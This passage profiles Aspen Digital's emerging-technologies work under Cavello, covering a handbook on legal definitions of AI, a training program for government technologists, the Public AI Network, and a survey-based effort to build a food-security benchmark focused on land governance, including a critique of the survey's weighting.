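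Garcia argues in his introduction that definitions have mattered more since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. He is right that a vague definition is now riskier, but he overstates slightly in writing that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies, since it can still expressly give an agency that power.

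The handbook sorts definitions into four families, according to the text they derive from: a 2018 US defence act, a recommendation by the OECD group of mostly rich countries, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 and the European Union's AI Act. The editors arranged them this way because drafters often copy old definitions without knowing the assumptions behind them. Nathan Walker shows in one chapter that several federal agencies still wrongly cite the 2018 definition, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Aspen Digital’s Defining Technologies of Our Time*.

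Cavello wrote the chapter on the 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which they had supported as a Senate fellow. They argue that a spreadsheet is a consequential technology if a company uses it to make consequential decisions, in response to critics who often complain that such bills are broad enough to cover one. The bill limits its scope by company size and type of decision, and it excludes web hosting and other technology that doesn't influence the outcome.

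Cavello supports the bill but criticizes it for never defining "decision", since a company's lawyers might argue that the word means a mental process and not an outcome. Cavello also thinks the language may need another look now that AI agents carry out whole series of actions for their users. The chapter then traces the definition through later documents, including the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and two Senate bills from 2023.

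Aspen Digital held a panel on Capitol Hill in March 2026 to accompany the print edition. Cavello was one of the speakers, and Wyden's office was a sponsor. People from 11 congressional offices and committees took part, so the handbook has reached its intended readers, but no source yet identifies a bill drafted with its help. Some readers may follow its last piece of advice and not define AI at all. In the online edition by Garcia, Tursman and colleagues, Garcia argues that a law against discrimination or unsafe products can often target the harm directly, whatever technology caused it.

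### Training for technologists in state and city government

Rising Civic AI Leaders serves technologists who have recently moved into state or local government. Each may be the only technical person in their department, and Aspen Digital worries that isolation and slow procedures drive them out early. The idea came from six months of research by Shanthi Bolla. Bolla (2024) reported in *Tech to Government* that governments were still learning what role, if any, AI should play in their work, or were only just leaving that stage.

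Aspen Digital runs the free online program with the Aspen Policy Academy, another part of the Institute. The 2025 course ran from 18 September to 20 November, with a five-hour orientation followed by two-hour Thursday sessions. Participants learned policy writing, public speaking and how to identify who has a stake in a decision. Unlike TechCongress fellows, they could keep their jobs while they trained.

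Aspen Digital's *Rising Civic AI Leaders* lists 21 participants, including Maryland's director of AI policy, a data scientist for the City of Boston and a privacy lead in San Francisco. This list is good evidence that the program reached the right people. Because the program aims to keep them in government, it should be judged by how many are still there a year or two later, a figure Aspen Digital has not published.

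### The Public AI Network

Public AI means AI systems and infrastructure intended to be accessible and accountable to the public and sustained as public goods. One example is CalCompute, the public computing infrastructure that California legislated for in 2025. Academics, labour organisations, technologists and public interest advocates are to govern it together.

The Public AI Network grew out of conversations at DWeb Camp, a conference about the decentralised web held in a Californian redwood forest. In the summer of 2023, Joshua Tan of Metagov, a research nonprofit that promotes digital self-governance, met Nick Garcia and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project there and found that they had been working separately on similar ideas. They met again later that summer to plan a white paper and opened an online workspace that autumn. According to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025),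 Cavello heard about the movement as a member of Metagov's board and began contributing. Support from the Rockefeller Foundation in late 2023 allowed Aspen Digital to take on a larger role.

The team first asked members what the network needed. Many wanted someone to manage projects and keep track of who was doing what. Over the next two years, Aspen Digital brought together over 150 people from over 100 organisations at five in-person meetings and convened the core members weekly. The largest event Aspen Digital describes, at the Library of Congress in August 2024, drew 79 people. By October 2025 the network had over 350 members.

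Aspen Digital's main lesson was that routine coordination is useful. Dull work such as running meetings and writing agendas helped members apply for grants together and agree on priorities. The team also learned that it had mistimed its surveys. It usually surveyed people just after an event, when they could say whether it had been worthwhile but not what would come of it. It now recommends asking again three to six months later.

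Without that later information, the attendance figures mostly show that Aspen Digital is good at gathering people. The team found better evidence of influence in academic publications, civil society papers and blogs, which contained over 20 references to the white paper it had helped write. Cavello's own part is clearest in the hosting. They co-chaired the AI track at DWeb Camp in 2024, and Aspen Digital's *Public AI Community Call* (2025) records that Cavello hosted the whole network's first call that September and gave a short talk on benchmarks there.

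### Why benchmarks, and why food

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks and a score used to compare AI systems. High scores help researchers publish and win grants, so a popular benchmark can determine what a field works on. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025) cites the protein structure prediction benchmark that inspired Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. An impact assessment, by contrast, examines an existing system.

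AI researchers have usually chosen the tasks that benchmarks test. Aspen Digital calls a benchmark "community-aligned" when its goals come from the people the AI system is meant to serve. It plans to bring together practitioners in a field, survey them, choose the most important problems and turn these into benchmarks with the help of AI researchers.

The team first tried the method on food security, meaning reliable access to enough nutritious food. In *Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), Aspen Digital compared the UN's Sustainable Development Goals by how much the public cares about each, how far behind schedule it is, whether AI could help and how much AI work already exists. Ending hunger was among the top priorities in a poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, and it was badly behind schedule. Only 3.6 percent of the 13,592 projects in a database of AI work on the goals dealt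 with hunger, compared with about 25 percent for health. The database counts projects, not money or results, but the gap is large enough to make food a sensible choice.

### The food security survey

Before the survey, the team consulted more than 35 practitioners and researchers through interviews, workshops and a webinar. It avoided talking about technology in the workshops and survey because people who start from a tool tend to look for places to use it. The team wanted to hear what practitioners needed, even if no existing system could provide it.

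The survey ran from July to September 2025 in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. Aspen Digital's *Feeding the Future* (2026), which credits Francisco Jure, Tursman and Cavello, reports that 115 people ranked six challenges and 98 of them then chose among 53 strategies. Of the 82 who described their experience, 31 had worked in the field for more than ten years. North America was overrepresented among the participants, so the team grouped them by the level of development of the regions where they worked, and gave more weight to regions with more food-insecure people.

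| Regions where participants work | Participants | Weight | Top challenge | Top strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less developed | 24 | 16.13 | Production and resource management | Inclusive land governance |
| More developed | 32 | 6.57 | Production and resource management | Grants combined with cheap loans and technical help |
| Most developed | 42 | 1.67 | Institutional capacity and governance | Grants combined with cheap loans and technical help |
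| Not stated | 40 | 3.32 | Institutional capacity and governance | Getting large retailers to stock more fresh food |

(The participants add up to more than 115 because 17 people worked in more than one group of regions.)

Aspen Digital's *Annex A* (2026) sets out the scoring. A challenge earned one point each time a participant ranked it first, half a point for second place, a third of a point for third place and so on. Participants then saw four strategies at a time and picked the one that would best address a given challenge. For each group of regions and each challenge, the team calculated

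strategy score = challenge score × (votes for the strategy ÷ times participants saw it).

It multiplied each result by the weight in the table and added up the results for all six challenges and all four groups.

"Inclusive land governance" ranked first. It means giving people a real say in the policies and laws on who may own and use land. More openness in how governments run food systems came second, and savings and small loans for cooperatives and other underserved groups came third. Better detection of financial fraud, a task fairly well suited to AI, came last.

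The general finding about governance is fairly reliable, because every group ranked institutional capacity and governance first or second among the challenges. The exact order of the strategies is much less reliable, because one or two people could have changed it. The 24 participants from less developed regions had by far the largest weight, and each answered about ten questions with four options apiece. Those roughly 960 options were spread over 318 combinations of strategy and challenge, so each strategy had about three chances to win a vote on each challenge.

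The weight for people who did not state a region also seems to be wrong. The team estimated how many food-insecure people this group represented by averaging the figures for the other three groups, weighted by number of participants. That average is about 620 million, but the team divided it by three, for no stated reason, and used 207 million. Land governance was not among this group's ten favourite strategies, so a larger weight might have put a different strategy at the top.

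Cavello discussed the survey in *Reboot*, an Aspen Digital interview from March 2026. They joked that ending world hunger is "the most 'Miss America' answer out there", a goal that everyone endorses but nobody has reached. Cavello said they would love it to be true that AI will vastly improve the world, as many people claim. They take the claim at face value and try to help developers find the problems that matter most. The interview's introduction sums up the findings as a call for stronger institutions, better governance and attention to "distributional challenges". If "distributional challenges" means getting food to people, it fits only the richest regions, since participants working in less developed and more developed regions ranked access and distribution last.

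### From the survey to a benchmark

In January 2026 the team merged the top two strategies into one broad recommendation about transparency and participation. In a later version of the report, Aspen Digital named only land governance, which became the focus of a 2026 working group. Aspen Digital's *AI for Food Security Working Group Nomination Form* asked each member for about ten hours of work between April and September to develop criteria for benchmarks.

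More than forty outside experts joined Aspen Digital's AI for Food Security Working Group. They include land specialists from the International Land Coalition and the Cadasta Foundation, AI researchers from Meta and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and staff of the World Bank and the Gates Foundation. Klein is also a member, as is Katya Klinova, Cavello's former colleague at the Partnership on AI, who now leads AI work on humanitarian aid and development at the United Nations. In April 2026 the team also held an online discussion of land governance in the United States.

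The group has to turn a political problem into tasks with answers that a computer can score. One task might be to summarise several hundred villagers' comments on a proposed land law, scored by how many of their objections the summary preserves. Another might be to explain a land law accurately in a local language. Both would be useful, but a model's high score will not make an official consult people if the official doesn't want to.

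Aspen Digital's *Reclaiming AI for Development* gives an example of this danger from international development, where many countries met targets for enrolling children in school while more than half of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read a simple text. A benchmark for land governance could fail in the same way if developers improved the score without changing anyone's access to land.

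Aspen Digital plans to hold a public contest once the criteria are ready. AI developers would build the datasets and scoring methods, and experts in AI and the public interest would judge them. After about a year and a half, the project has a survey, a chosen problem and a group of experts, but the newest publications in Aspen Digital's *Our Reports* in late November 2026 did not include a finished benchmark.

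### Whether developers will use it

Even a good benchmark has no effect if developers ignore it. *Reclaiming AI for Development* acknowledges that researchers and companies currently have little incentive to look beyond the dominant benchmarks. A high score in land governance probably would not attract customers and investors the way a high score in mathematics or programming does.

The team's first answer is to make it "as easy as possible to do the right thing". It believes many developers want to do socially useful work but don't know what the public needs, and that a benchmark puts those needs in a form developers already use. The approach should work for academics looking for a worthwhile problem and for company researchers with some choice of projects, but it does little to persuade a company that already knows about the need and sees no money in it.

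The second answer concerns funding. *Reclaiming AI for Development* proposes that development banks help create the benchmarks and then reward progress, for instance by paying for verified improvements in nutrition or by guaranteeing loans to promising projects. That would give companies an incentive, but no bank has publicly committed to it. The timing is also bad, because many countries are cutting foreign aid. Cavello has argued against such cuts in a post that the Aspen Institute lists among their writings, describing international development as an investment in soft power while the United States competes with China over AI.

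### Other roles

Alongside the Aspen job, Cavello still sits on the board of Metagov and is a research fellow in Siegel Family Endowment's 2025–2026 class. Siegel also funds much of their team's work, including the primers, the handbook and the benchmarks project.

Cavello has also been assistant program chair of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. A biography that the Aspen Institute was using in April 2026 lists this as a current role, but the newest one, from late November 2026, dates it to 2025. The post is unusual for someone with an economics degree and a career mostly in policy, and it put Cavello in contact with the researchers who would have to adopt the team's benchmarks. The newest biography still lists Cavello as Director of Emerging Technologies, and no source reports a change since then.
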